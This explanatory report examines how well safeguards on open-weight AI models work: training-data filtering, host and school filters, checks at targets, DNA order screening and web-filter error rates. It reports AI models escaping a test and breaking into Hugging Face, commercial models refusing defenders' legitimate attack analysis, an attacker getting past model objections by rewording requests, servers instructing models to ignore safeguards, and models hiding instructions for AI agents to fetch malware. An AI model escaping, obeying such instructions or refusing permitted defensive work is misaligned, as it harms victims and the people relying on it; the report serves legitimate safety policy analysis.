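O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model learned from the full collection of text, and the others from versions without most of the biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

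The team had hundreds of millions of documents to check, so they needed a method that used little computing power. They first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stayed in. In the fuller version of the method, a small classifier then checked whether the rest were really about the dangerous subjects. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

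O'Brien and colleagues applied this method at two strengths. The stronger filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the main training text. The weaker filter treated the main training text the same way but used the classifier in the last stage of training, which reduced the share of documents removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5%. The team chose to remove too much rather than too little, so the filters also removed a good deal of harmless biology. That would count as a high overblocking rate in a filter on users' questions, but in a filter on training data it reduces what the model knows.

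The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions about subjects close to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Guessing would score 25%, and the team had trained the unfiltered model until it reached 50%. The filtered models scored low on these questions and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. The team then trained them further on the missing subjects, as an attacker with the weights might. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text. Other methods of making models resist tampering have usually failed within a few hundred steps, and *TamperBench* found much the same.

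This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants safeguards to keep working after a model is downloaded, but the test stopped at 10,000 steps. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the original training text, and a well-funded group could afford more. It would also need the right documents and some expertise, which would be a real barrier for an amateur but less so for a state.

The defence also fails if the user supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put relevant text in the prompt, as a search tool would, the filtered models could use it. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects helped, but no combination they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the documents. A filtered model therefore offers the most protection when the dangerous information is hard to find elsewhere.

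It is uncertain how well the method works on larger models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, about 46 times as many as the models in the experiment. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. They also cite a study that found one version of data filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. In research so far, filtering out a whole field of science has worked better than filtering out a narrow topic or trying to make a model less willing to produce abuse.

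Data filtering also depends on the developer's willingness to do it, as an outer filter depends on the deployer's. Removing virology from one model's training data achieves little if people can download an equally capable model trained on virology from the same repository.

Hacking ability is particularly hard to remove by filtering training data. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can do this, since defenders also need to understand attacks. Skills learned after pretraining are a further difficulty. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and says that every improvement came from post-training, which Axios reports included practice at cyber tasks in controlled environments. Filtering the training text would not obviously have prevented what the model learned from that practice.

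## The view that partial barriers and checks at the point of harm are worth having

Some writers think partial defences are worth building, even though they accept that developers can't easily keep hacking skill out of the models they publish and that filters around a model don't affect people who run it at home. They expect some people to get hold of an unfiltered model, and ask how much of the resulting harm anyone can still prevent.

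Supporters of this view make two arguments. The first is that most people give up when something takes effort, so even a filter that can be bypassed stops a lot of casual misuse. The second is that an attack usually has to reach a target, whatever model the attacker uses, and a defence at the target doesn't depend on any model's refusal training. The two arguments fail in different circumstances, so it helps to consider them separately.

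### Small obstacles

The argument about users draws on research on censorship. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017), the political scientist Margaret Roberts described three methods that Chinese officials use. They threaten prominent people such as journalists and activists with punishment, which she calls fear. They flood the internet with distracting posts. They also create friction, which leaves information available but makes it take more time or money to reach.

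Her main example of friction is the Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites. People can get round it by sending their traffic through a virtual private network (VPN), but in surveys only 3–5% of urban residents said they used one. Many of those who knew about VPNs but didn't use them said they had no reason to, didn't know how, or found it too much bother, and very few said they were afraid.

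Roberts described how the Firewall harms Chinese scientists and businesses, and she wanted the US government to treat it as a trade barrier, so she wasn't recommending friction. But friction works the same way whatever the censor's aims. A pupil at home who wants to ask a refusal-free model about ransomware has to learn that such models exist, pick one, download a very large file and install a program to run it. None of this is hard, but a pupil who is only mildly curious may not bother.

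The comparison slightly overstates how well AI filters would work, though. Roberts says that Chinese users had attractive domestic websites to turn to instead, but someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate won't accept another kind of image as a substitute. A VPN also takes time or money for as long as someone uses it, while a pupil needs to download a model only once and can then copy it for friends.

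Critics reply that the people who get past a barrier tend to be the most determined. Roberts' own evidence supports them. People who got round the Firewall had higher incomes, more education and more interest in politics than those who didn't, so they had stronger reasons to evade it and more means of doing so. If misuse of AI follows the same pattern, the people who get past a filter will be the ones likely to do the most harm.

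Friction can also backfire when it is imposed suddenly. Roberts and a co-author found that when China blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong, the block prompted what they believe were millions of VPN downloads, and people went on to use other blocked sites. A school that abruptly blocked a chatbot its pupils used every day might likewise teach some of them to run a model locally. Gomes (2026) makes a similar argument about whole countries in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative is likely to push use to places with less oversight. A filter is therefore less likely to backfire when a permitted service already does most of what people want.

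For criminals, the main deterrent may be the risk of exposure. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that hosts' logs deterred attackers even when they could persuade a model to help, because an investigator might later learn their methods and targets. He thinks this changed when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which attackers could run privately on eight high-end chips. If he is right, logging on hosted services was a useful barrier, and an open-weight release removed much of it. However, his evidence that attackers had been holding back is fairly limited, and at least one attacker had not been.

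### Defending the target

That attacker was a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed, hosted models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes what the security firm OALABS Research found in his working files. His instructions were often vague, and the models filled in the gaps. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged nine, so the models objected in at most about 1% of sessions. When a model objected, he reworded the request and stressed that he had permission to test the network.

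This single case can't show how many other people gave up. The man was also careless enough to edit his CV on the server he was attacking from, so he may not have thought much about logs, as a more careful criminal might have. Still, the case counts against controls on the model, and Uren thinks an attacker could now do the same with an open-weight model at home. He calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing the systems that attackers target.

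Uren attributes the missed sessions to missing context, the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor raised about phishing. The host couldn't tell an authorised test from a crime, but each of the 14 companies could know whether it had hired someone to test its network. This is probably the best reason to put a check at the target, and it applies regardless of one's view of open-weight models.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the idea, starting from the falling cost of training. The computing to train GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people become able to build a given model, controlling who has it gets harder, and could eventually mean policing individual citizens. Such controls also block good uses, since a filter on virology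 hinders medical students too.

They therefore recommend adaptation, which means accepting that an ability exists and has spread, and reducing the harm that follows. Britain did something like this with cars, when speed limits and safety campaigns helped cut pedestrian deaths. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance). It can warn staff about suspicious messages and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files (defence). It can also keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief can't rely on what was stolen (remedy).

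This scheme divides the outer filters into two groups. Bernardi and colleagues group a host's filter on prompts and answers with controls on the model's abilities, because it changes what the user can get the model to do. They count a company's mail filter as a defence, and they want both kinds of measure. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also want both in *Beyond the Binary*. They would release models openly only after evidence of safety, and would also spend money on preparing the public. Bernardi and colleagues expressly make no claims about the merits of the measures they list, so their paper is useful for working out where a defence could go, but not how often one succeeds.

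Defences at the point of harm also have to be in place at every target. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) includes a report on Romania's land registry agency, where a hacker reportedly got in with valid login details, failed to extort money, and wiped the database and its backups. Official websites stayed down for a week and the property market stopped. The report doesn't mention AI, but an attacker with AI would have met the same defences. Saxe proposes getting the best AI tools to defenders quickly, but many of the organisations that most need them, such as small councils and clinics, may be the slowest to install them.

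### Email, intrusions and images

Checks at the point of harm are possible only when the model's output must later pass through a system that someone else controls, and some harms don't require that.

A phishing scam like the office worker's has to get past mail providers and then the bank. Providers can spot thousands of similar messages more easily than one. AI removes some of that advantage by writing each message differently, so providers have to rely more on checking the sender and the link.

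The success rates that mail providers report may overstate how well their filters work. A provider can count the messages it blocks, but it learns about a missed one only if somebody reports it or the provider detects it later. Much of what it blocks is crude spam, so a provider with a very high overall rate could still miss most of the carefully written messages aimed at one company's accountant.

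Fraudsters can also bypass network filters. Uren mentions a gang that drove around London with an "SMS blaster", a device that imitates a phone mast and sends fraudulent texts straight to nearby phones. The messages never cross the phone company's network, so its filters can't stop them. But this was considerably more dangerous for the gang than sending email, because they had to carry incriminating equipment around a city. The ringleader received a 48-month sentence.

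Malware and intruders pass through systems that the victim controls, often several. An intruder has to log in or exploit a flaw, move between machines and take data out, and monitoring software may detect any of these steps. People are often the weak point. Scattered Spider, a group of mostly young hackers, often got past two-factor authentication by persuading a company's IT support desk to reset it.

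AI can help defenders respond to attacks. When OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model whose safeguards didn't block the work, on its own hardware. This let it go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when the job would normally have taken days. The analysis helped Hugging Face respond quickly, but only after the intruders had got in.

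Police can slow criminals down by disrupting the services they rely on. Operation Endgame, an international campaign against criminal software services, disrupted a program called Bumblebee in May 2024, but it was back by October. Another service returned within three months. Uren compares the work to mowing a lawn, since it has to be repeated. The security firm Proofpoint still found that criminals lost time and effort rebuilding their methods after such disruptions.

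The case for checks is more mixed for sexual deepfakes and child abuse images. A large platform can compare the digital fingerprint of a posted image with a list of known abuse images. A newly generated image won't be on the list, so the platform also needs a classifier that assesses what the image shows. The classifier may catch child abuse images, but it can't determine whether an adult shown in a deepfake consented. And the image may never reach a platform. A pupil can show it to classmates on a phone, and a blackmailer needs to send it only to the victim. Making or keeping images of child abuse is a serious wrong even if no one shares them. Checks on sharing can reduce how far deepfakes and abuse images spread, but one copy reaching the wrong person may cause most of the harm to the person depicted.

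### Orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers can measure a filter much more easily when they make the test items themselves and know how many it should have caught. A team led by Microsoft did this for synthetic DNA. Many of the commercial suppliers that sell DNA to laboratories use software to check each order for genes from dangerous organisms and toxins.

In October 2025, Wittmann and co-authors published a test of four DNA screening programs in *Science*. They used AI design tools to produce altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, about 76,000 in all according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The programs flagged nearly all of the original proteins but were far less consistent on the altered ones. Two programs did fairly well, one had mixed results and one missed most of the designs, according to an account quoted in Schneier's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon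 Arms Race* (2025). *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one program flagged only about 23%.

The team warned the makers, and three of the four updated their software. Ticong reports an average detection rate of 72% after the updates, while Science News reports that the programs missed about 3% of variants. These figures probably cover different sets of designs. Many of the designs would never have folded into a working protein, and the programs mostly did not flag them. The 3% miss rate fits the designs that matter, those most likely to work.

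The experiment ran entirely on computers, so it couldn't show whether any of the missed designs would be harmful. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, tested harmless proteins in the laboratory and found that current design tools couldn't reliably rewrite a protein so that it kept working and escaped the screening. The screening software also does well on more ordinary material. In a blind test that Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every program caught more than 95% of the sequences it should have.

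Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, then ran a harder test, giving the programs only short pieces of each design. Two of the four programs did well without further changes. Another missed many dangerous pieces, and the last raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. Because the test used only designs that at least three of the programs had flagged when whole, it shows that cutting up a design doesn't easily hide it, but not how the programs would do on designs they had already missed. Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of software to fail if AI learns to design working proteins that barely resemble known ones. Schneier expects the design tools to improve faster than the detectors.

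The software also protects nobody if a supplier doesn't use it or can't see enough of what a customer is buying. Esvelt (2024), in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, told the US Senate that his team, with the FBI's approval, had ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six of them shipped the fragments, and no supplier had a way of knowing what the others were sending.

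Screening can be useful even if some DNA suppliers don't do it, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) from IFP, a Washington think tank that wants screening to be compulsory. IFP cites LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. IFP thinks uncertainty about which suppliers screen could deter attackers in the same way. In IFP's own model, however, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, and the risk falls meaningfully only when about 70–80% of suppliers take part.

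The two findings seem to conflict because they involve criminals who take the risk a different number of times. A professional who steals 50 cars, each with a 2% chance of carrying a transmitter, has about a 64% chance of taking at least one that does. Somebody who needs a single DNA order takes the risk only once. Low coverage can therefore gradually reduce the trade in stolen cars but offer little protection against a rare attacker.

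Coverage is still some way from IFP's target. The White House issued a stricter screening policy in November 2026, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that it binds only buyers with federal research money and doesn't take full effect until October 2027. The policy does address benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make its own DNA without a supplier, much as running a model locally removes the host. It requires these machines to refuse any job that approved software hasn't authorised.

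### Harms that need volume and harms that need one success

Written instructions used offline may never pass through a later check. If a model on a laptop explains how to make a weapon from household materials, nobody else may know until the attack. A shop might notice an odd purchase, but it can tell little about a buyer's intent from ordinary goods. IFP and its partners compared more than 200 other places to intervene against biological weapons, including sales of pipettes and safety cabinets, and judged none as promising as DNA orders. Someone who asks how to hurt themselves may not need to buy or send anything.

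Where a later check exists, its value depends on how many attempts must succeed to cause the harm. As an invented example, suppose a fraudster sends 100,000 phishing emails, and 1% of the people who receive one would give up a password. A filter that misses 3% of the emails would cut the number of victims from 1,000 to about 30, and the bank may still protect some of them. The fraudster can send more, but that takes more accounts and gives the mail providers more examples to learn from. Fraud of this kind needs volume and delivery, so each check can reduce it, even if none is very good.

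Intrusion falls somewhere in between. One employee's password may be enough to get a hacker into a company, so a mail filter that stops 97% of phishing emails could still fail. But the hacker must then take more steps before doing serious damage, and the company can recover from much of that damage if its backups survive.

Now apply the same 3% to an attacker who needs one dangerous DNA order to go through. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance, then

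chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − 0.97^n

If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26% after ten attempts and just over half after 23. This assumes that nobody acts on the failures. If the supplier reports the first suspicious order and the police find the buyer, there is no second attempt, and the chance stays at 3%. For this kind of harm, a filter that only blocks is therefore much weaker than one that also alerts someone.

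Very few people seem to try to order dangerous DNA. According to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), the large supplier Twist Bioscience has referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, and its head of biosecurity thinks the number of people attempting misuse may be close to zero. That is a better reason for calm than the detection rate, though the referrals include only orders that somebody noticed, and AI may increase the number of people able to try. A 3% miss rate is also more serious here than in phishing, where a filter that catches the other 97% of emails prevents nearly all of the fraud. A single order for a pandemic virus could do all of the harm if it got through, so the same miss rate would make a catastrophe less likely without limiting its damage.

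## How much use of open-weight models passes through a filter

A mail provider or a DNA supplier can stop a harmful act without knowing which model, if any, helped with it. A host, a school or an internet provider can act only on traffic that reaches it, so the value of its filter depends first on coverage, meaning how much harmful use starts on a filtered route. People disagree about coverage partly because they picture different users. Supporters of filtering by deployers tend to picture customers of a hosted service, while people who doubt it works tend to picture someone with a downloaded copy.

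Nobody has measured how much use of open-weight models passes through a filter. Researchers have counted the text that some hosts process, the downloads of some models, and the servers that owners have left open to the internet, but they haven't separated harmful use from the rest. An estimate has to start with where people in general run open-weight models, then allow for criminals choosing differently.

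### What the hosts' figures show

The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests on to hundreds of models run by other companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic and found that open-weight models handled about a third of it by late 2025. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz) shows that share rising to 69.1% in a 2026 snapshot. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports 56% in August on a similar service run by Vercel. OpenRouter's total traffic has grown even faster than the open-weight share. It handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, up from about 7 trillion in a week a year earlier, according to *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026).

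A lot of open-weight use therefore passes through servers where somebody could filter it. But a routing service counts only its own traffic, so its figures can't show how hosted use compares with local use. Yicai Global points out that the figures also leave out the large clouds, developers' own services and companies' own machines.

Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". He reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' customised models alone. That exceeds the total for OpenRouter, the best-studied source, whose weekly figure works out at 30 trillion a day. Amazon and Microsoft probably host a lot of open-weight use too, but Lambert hasn't seen them break down their figures by type of model.

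The Fireworks figure is also a reason to want filters on hosts, because customising a model can weaken its refusals by accident.

None of this shows how much of the traffic is harmful. Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to prompts or answers. OpenRouter ran about 0.25% of them through a Google classifier, which sorted them by subject, such as programming, roleplay or translation, based on up to the first 1,000 characters of the prompt. The study's categories don't include fraud or malicious code, so a request for ransomware would probably count as programming. Customers had to opt in to this sampling, in return for a discount, so a careful criminal could avoid it by paying full price.

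Token counts are a poor measure of harm. Suppose a home computer produces 30 tokens a second and a phishing email takes 300. The computer could write about 8,600 emails a day using 2.6 million tokens, which is less than a ten-millionth of OpenRouter's daily traffic. A programmer's AI agent might use as many tokens on an ordinary task. Local use could therefore account for a large share of fraud even if it were a tiny share of all tokens.

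### Hosts that don't have to filter

A prompt sent to a hosted model can reach it without passing through a filter, as happens when Abliteration's customers leave out its policy gateway. Other hosts keep more control, such as Mistral AI, whose terms allow it to monitor use of its products by automated means, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from a site that tracks companies' terms. But being allowed to monitor use doesn't commit a host to blocking anything, and no one has published a count of how many hosts run a guard model in front of their open-weight models.

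People can also run open-weight models on rented servers. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers. They warned that Z.ai's service, or another company's, might give different results, especially on safeguards. An attacker can rent servers in the same way, and there may then be no guard model even though the prompts leave the attacker's home. The cloud company never reads the prompts, but it knows who is paying and can close the account if somebody complains.

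The law closes only part of this gap. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which would include model repositories, to respond to notices of illegal content, but it rules out a general duty to monitor what they store. US federal law has long required online providers to report child sexual abuse material they discover, but not to search for it. China's 2023 interim measures go further and make companies that offer generative AI services to the public responsible for the content, which in practice means filtering it. None of these rules puts a filter on a model that someone runs alone at home. A ban on open weights would at least limit new releases, but Washington debated one this summer and declined it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

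### GLM-5.3 and the cost of avoiding a host

The size of the best open-weight models still pushes many users towards hosts. A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it at a useful speed, and a simple formula gives the space they need:

size in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

GLM-5.3, the model that can build working attacks on browsers, has about 753 billion parameters. (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion, which matches the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash.) At 16 bits each, the parameters take up about 1,500 gigabytes. Volunteers and companies shrink models through quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits and somewhat reduces quality. In *GLM-5.3*, the German IT site KIberblick lists a 467-gigabyte version that averages roughly four to five bits per parameter. The most compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes and is noticeably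 lower in quality.

An ordinary laptop can't hold any of these. KIberblick calculates that a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, at a little over 10,000 euros, could just about load the 467-gigabyte version. That price is high for a curious pupil but not for a gang that expects to steal more. Users can also rent the hardware instead of buying it. Saxe put the requirement for GLM-5.2 at eight high-end chips, and GLM-5.3 should need about the same because it uses the same base model.

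KIberblick argues that anyone who can afford such hardware could have paid $20 for access to a hosted model, so the release lowers the barrier to attackers less than the headlines suggest. This is persuasive for attackers whom hosts would serve anyway, but an attacker whom hosts keep blocking may find it worth paying 10,000 euros for a machine without a filter.

Honest users also have reasons to leave filtered routes. After commercial models refused to analyse the July attack on Hugging Face, Boudier (2026) published *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide that encourages security teams to set up their own open model in advance. A count of private GLM-5.3 installations would therefore include many defenders and couldn't be used to estimate a crime rate.

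Most people still use hosts because of cost. In a survey that Mozilla published with the research firm SlashData, the most common challenge in using open models was infrastructure or computing costs, which 27% of developers named. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

Z.ai kept some influence over the largest hosts through its licence, which the Italian IT company noze describes in *GLM-5.3*. Almost anyone may use, change and sell the model. But a company whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months must pass a Z.ai security review before selling access to the model as a service. That covers Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but not most specialist hosts. The clause exempts products that use the model only for particular features, and services such as OpenRouter that relay requests to somebody else's copy.

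Z.ai decides what the review examines, and the licence doesn't require hosts to have a filter. The clause might even reduce coverage slightly if the large clouds decided the review wasn't worth the trouble and their customers moved to smaller hosts with fewer people working on abuse.

GLM-5.3-Flash has no such clause. Its MIT licence imposes almost no conditions. It is also more popular than the full model, with 441,348 downloads by 2 September compared with 94,403. One automated system can download a file many times, so these aren't counts of people. Flash also had the third-highest traffic on OpenRouter in late November, at 12.2 trillion tokens in a week. People do use hosts for a model they could legally run themselves, though Flash, at 321 billion parameters, is far too large for most home computers.

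### A model that fits on a laptop

The same formula gives a very different result for Dolphin 3.0, the refusal-free model that the pupil might run at home. It has eight billion parameters, so at four bits each it needs about 4 gigabytes, and a little more in practice. Many ordinary laptops can run it. The pupil can download the model once and run it with Ollama, a free program that runs models on one's own computer. By default, Ollama accepts only requests from the same machine. The pupil can then ask how ransomware spreads and get an answer with the Wi-Fi switched off.

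In a harmless example from Mozilla, farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf with a phone, and a model stored on the phone gives a diagnosis without needing a signal.

Coverage is likely to be lower for fraud, which a small model can assist, than for the most difficult hacking, which still needs a large one. Dolphin can write a convincing email in a bank's name, but that doesn't mean it could find an unknown flaw in a browser, as GLM-5.3 did.

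That difference may not last. Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data end in August 2025. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers may tune small models to do well on particular tests. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* later described the lag as a year or less.

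If the same lag applied to hacking, by about April 2027 a gaming computer could run a model that hacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which was announced in April 2026. But Epoch AI measured the lag using tests of general knowledge and reasoning, along with users' preferences between answers. Building attacks may depend more on a model's size. Mozilla's newer comparison shows that hardware still makes a difference. On an index of general ability, the best model that fits on one graphics chip scores 23 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one server scores 10 points below.

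### Servers left open to the internet

Local use is hard to count because it leaves little trace. Researchers can, however, count the computers whose owners have changed Ollama's settings so that it answers requests from the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day scan in which the security firms SentinelOne and Censys found 175,108 of these machines in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that a little over 30% of them were in China.

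The total overstates the network's usual size. The researchers saw 36% of the machines only once, and about 23,000 machines accounted for most of the activity. But a laptop with Ollama's default settings would never appear in such a scan, so the number of people running models privately could be many times higher.

In one classification of the exposed machines, 32% were with the largest cloud companies and 32% were on telephone and home broadband networks. The researchers couldn't classify the network type for 19%. A large cloud company can switch off a machine it hosts, but when the machine is in somebody's home, the internet provider may be the only company with any power over it, and may not know that it is running a model.

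These servers also give attackers something close to free hosting. Anyone who finds one without a password can send it prompts while the owner pays for the electricity, and there is no account to close and no usage monitoring. The most common models had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, which is large enough to write spam. SentinelLABS found at least 201 machines, about one in 870, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. But the researchers could read only the instructions that a server revealed, and a model with its refusals already removed wouldn't need them.

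A school gateway could block these machines by allowing only approved websites. An internet provider would need to keep updating a list of their addresses as machines came and went, and it would risk cutting off homes and businesses whose owners had made a mistake in the settings.

### The repository as a checkpoint

A repository such as Hugging Face can affect people whom no later filter will reach. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which indicate that someone has removed the safeguards. Heretic is a tool for doing this. The site had 3.27 million public model repositories in November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), so the tagged models made up roughly 0.2%. Removing them would leave nearly all the site's models in place, though uploaders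 could respond by leaving off the tags.

Hugging Face's policy bans some of these models, but it is unclear which. ConductAtlas quotes a rule against content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". A model that answers every question isn't necessarily designed to do any of those things. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing the safeguards just turns a model into "an answering machine".

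In early October, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Marketing alone doesn't seem to explain the removal, because another altered GLM-5.3, from a different creator, stayed up with a description saying that it was "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its creator claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and software that records what people type. The creator of the deleted model also kept another altered GLM-5.3 on the site, which users could download after accepting some conditions. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and left the others.

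The rules give the company wide discretion. ConductAtlas notes that one clause allows case-by-case moderation without setting out criteria or a process. Uploaders must also reduce the risk of misuse before they publish, but by ConductAtlas' summary this applies to material that could help produce child sexual exploitation or support terrorism, so it wouldn't obviously cover hacking.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering everyone copies with the safeguards already removed still creates a risk.

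Hugging Face can act quickly when a model harms the people who download it. On 27 November the security firm malspark reported that five supposedly uncensored models, downloaded 2,428 times, contained malware or hidden instructions for AI agents to fetch it. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November. But copies remained on people's computers, and one of the files was still available from Ollama's library. KIberblick identified it by its digital fingerprint, which exactly matched that of the known file. Repositories could share lists of such fingerprints, but even a small change to a file changes its fingerprint.

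Users sometimes move whole collections of models from one site to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai users organised on the chat service Discord to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face. The models remained online, though no longer on the site where people had gone to find them.

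China blocked the Hugging Face repository in 2023, and many users there turned to mirrors, which copy its files to other addresses. Alibaba also runs a Chinese repository, ModelScope. China still had more exposed Ollama servers than any other country in SentinelLABS's scan. This is weak evidence about refusal-free models, since Chinese companies publish many open-weight models and the government may never have meant to stop people running them. But it suggests that blocking one repository won't keep downloadable models out of a country where people can use others.

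### A rough estimate

If harmful use followed general use, hosts would be in a position to see much of it. What their filters could cover depends on two shares:

coverage by hosts = share of harmful use that is hosted × share of that hosted use behind a filter

Suppose that 80% of casual misuse takes place on hosted services and that half of those services have a filter. Then 40% of casual misuse would pass through a filter. For a fraud gang that does 80% of its writing on its own computer and uses similar hosts for the rest, the figure would be 10%. These inputs are guesses, but the share of hosts that filter matters as much as the share of misuse that is hosted, and companies could increase filtering without changing anything on users' own computers. If every host filtered, coverage would double to 80% for casual misuse and to only 20% for the gang.

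Coverage can be much higher where one organization owns the devices and the network. A school can send all web traffic from its own laptops through its gateway and stop pupils installing Ollama on them, so nearly all use in class could pass through a filter. A company can do much the same with its employees, but it may also run open-weight models on its own servers, where it has to install the filter itself.

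Hosts could replace some of these guesses with data. OpenRouter already sorts a sample of prompts by subject, and it or Fireworks could use a classifier to check a sample for suspected fraud or malicious code and publish the results. That would give a first estimate of the base rate on hosted services, although the classifier would make some errors and the estimate would not cover local use.

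## How accurate web filters have proved since the 1990s

A filter that traffic passes through still has to distinguish harmful traffic from harmless traffic. Filters on AI prompts are too new to have a long record, but schools, libraries, families and internet providers have filtered websites since the 1990s, mainly to keep children away from pornography. The many tests of those filters often seem to contradict each other, partly because researchers measured different things.

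### Two ways to count wrong blocks

In *Calculating Error Rates For Filtering Software*, Resnick, Hansen and Richardson (2004) separated two measures that testers had both been calling overblocking. The overblocking rate is the share of all acceptable sites that a filter blocks. The other measure is the share of blocked sites that the filter should have left open.

*Internet Filters* (Heins, Cho and Feldman, 2006), a survey of filter tests for the Brennan Center for Justice, repeats an example in which two filters have the same wrong-block share but very different overblocking rates. The test list includes 100 acceptable sites. Filter A blocks 99 of them, along with 99 bad sites, while filter B blocks one acceptable site and one bad one. Half of each filter's blocks are wrong, so both have a wrong-block share of 50%. But the overblocking rate, which is the share of acceptable sites blocked,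 is 99% for A and 1% for B.

A tester can also change the share of blocks that are wrong, without changing the filter, by testing more or fewer acceptable sites. Suppose a filter blocks 90 of 100 pornographic sites and 1% of acceptable ones. If the test list includes 100 acceptable sites, one of the filter's 91 blocks is wrong. If it includes 10,000 acceptable sites, 100 of the filter's 190 blocks are wrong.

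Resnick and colleagues thought the overblocking rate mattered more for free expression than the wrong-block share. Heins and colleagues were wary of both measures, because even 1% of the web is millions of pages, and one of them may be the page somebody needs. Both are still useful, since the overblocking rate affects a pupil doing homework and the wrong-block share affects a teacher who checks the gateway's log of blocked requests for signs of pupils in trouble.

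Peacefire's *Study of Average Error Rates for Censorware Programs* shows how much the choice of denominator can affect a headline error rate. In 2000 Peacefire, which campaigned against filters, tested SurfWatch on 1,000 working .com addresses. SurfWatch blocked 51, of which 42 weren't pornographic, and Peacefire published an error rate of 82%, the share of blocked sites that were blocked wrongly. Since nearly all of the 1,000 sites were acceptable, the overblocking rate, meaning the share of acceptable sites that were blocked, was only about 4%.

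### Library filters on trial

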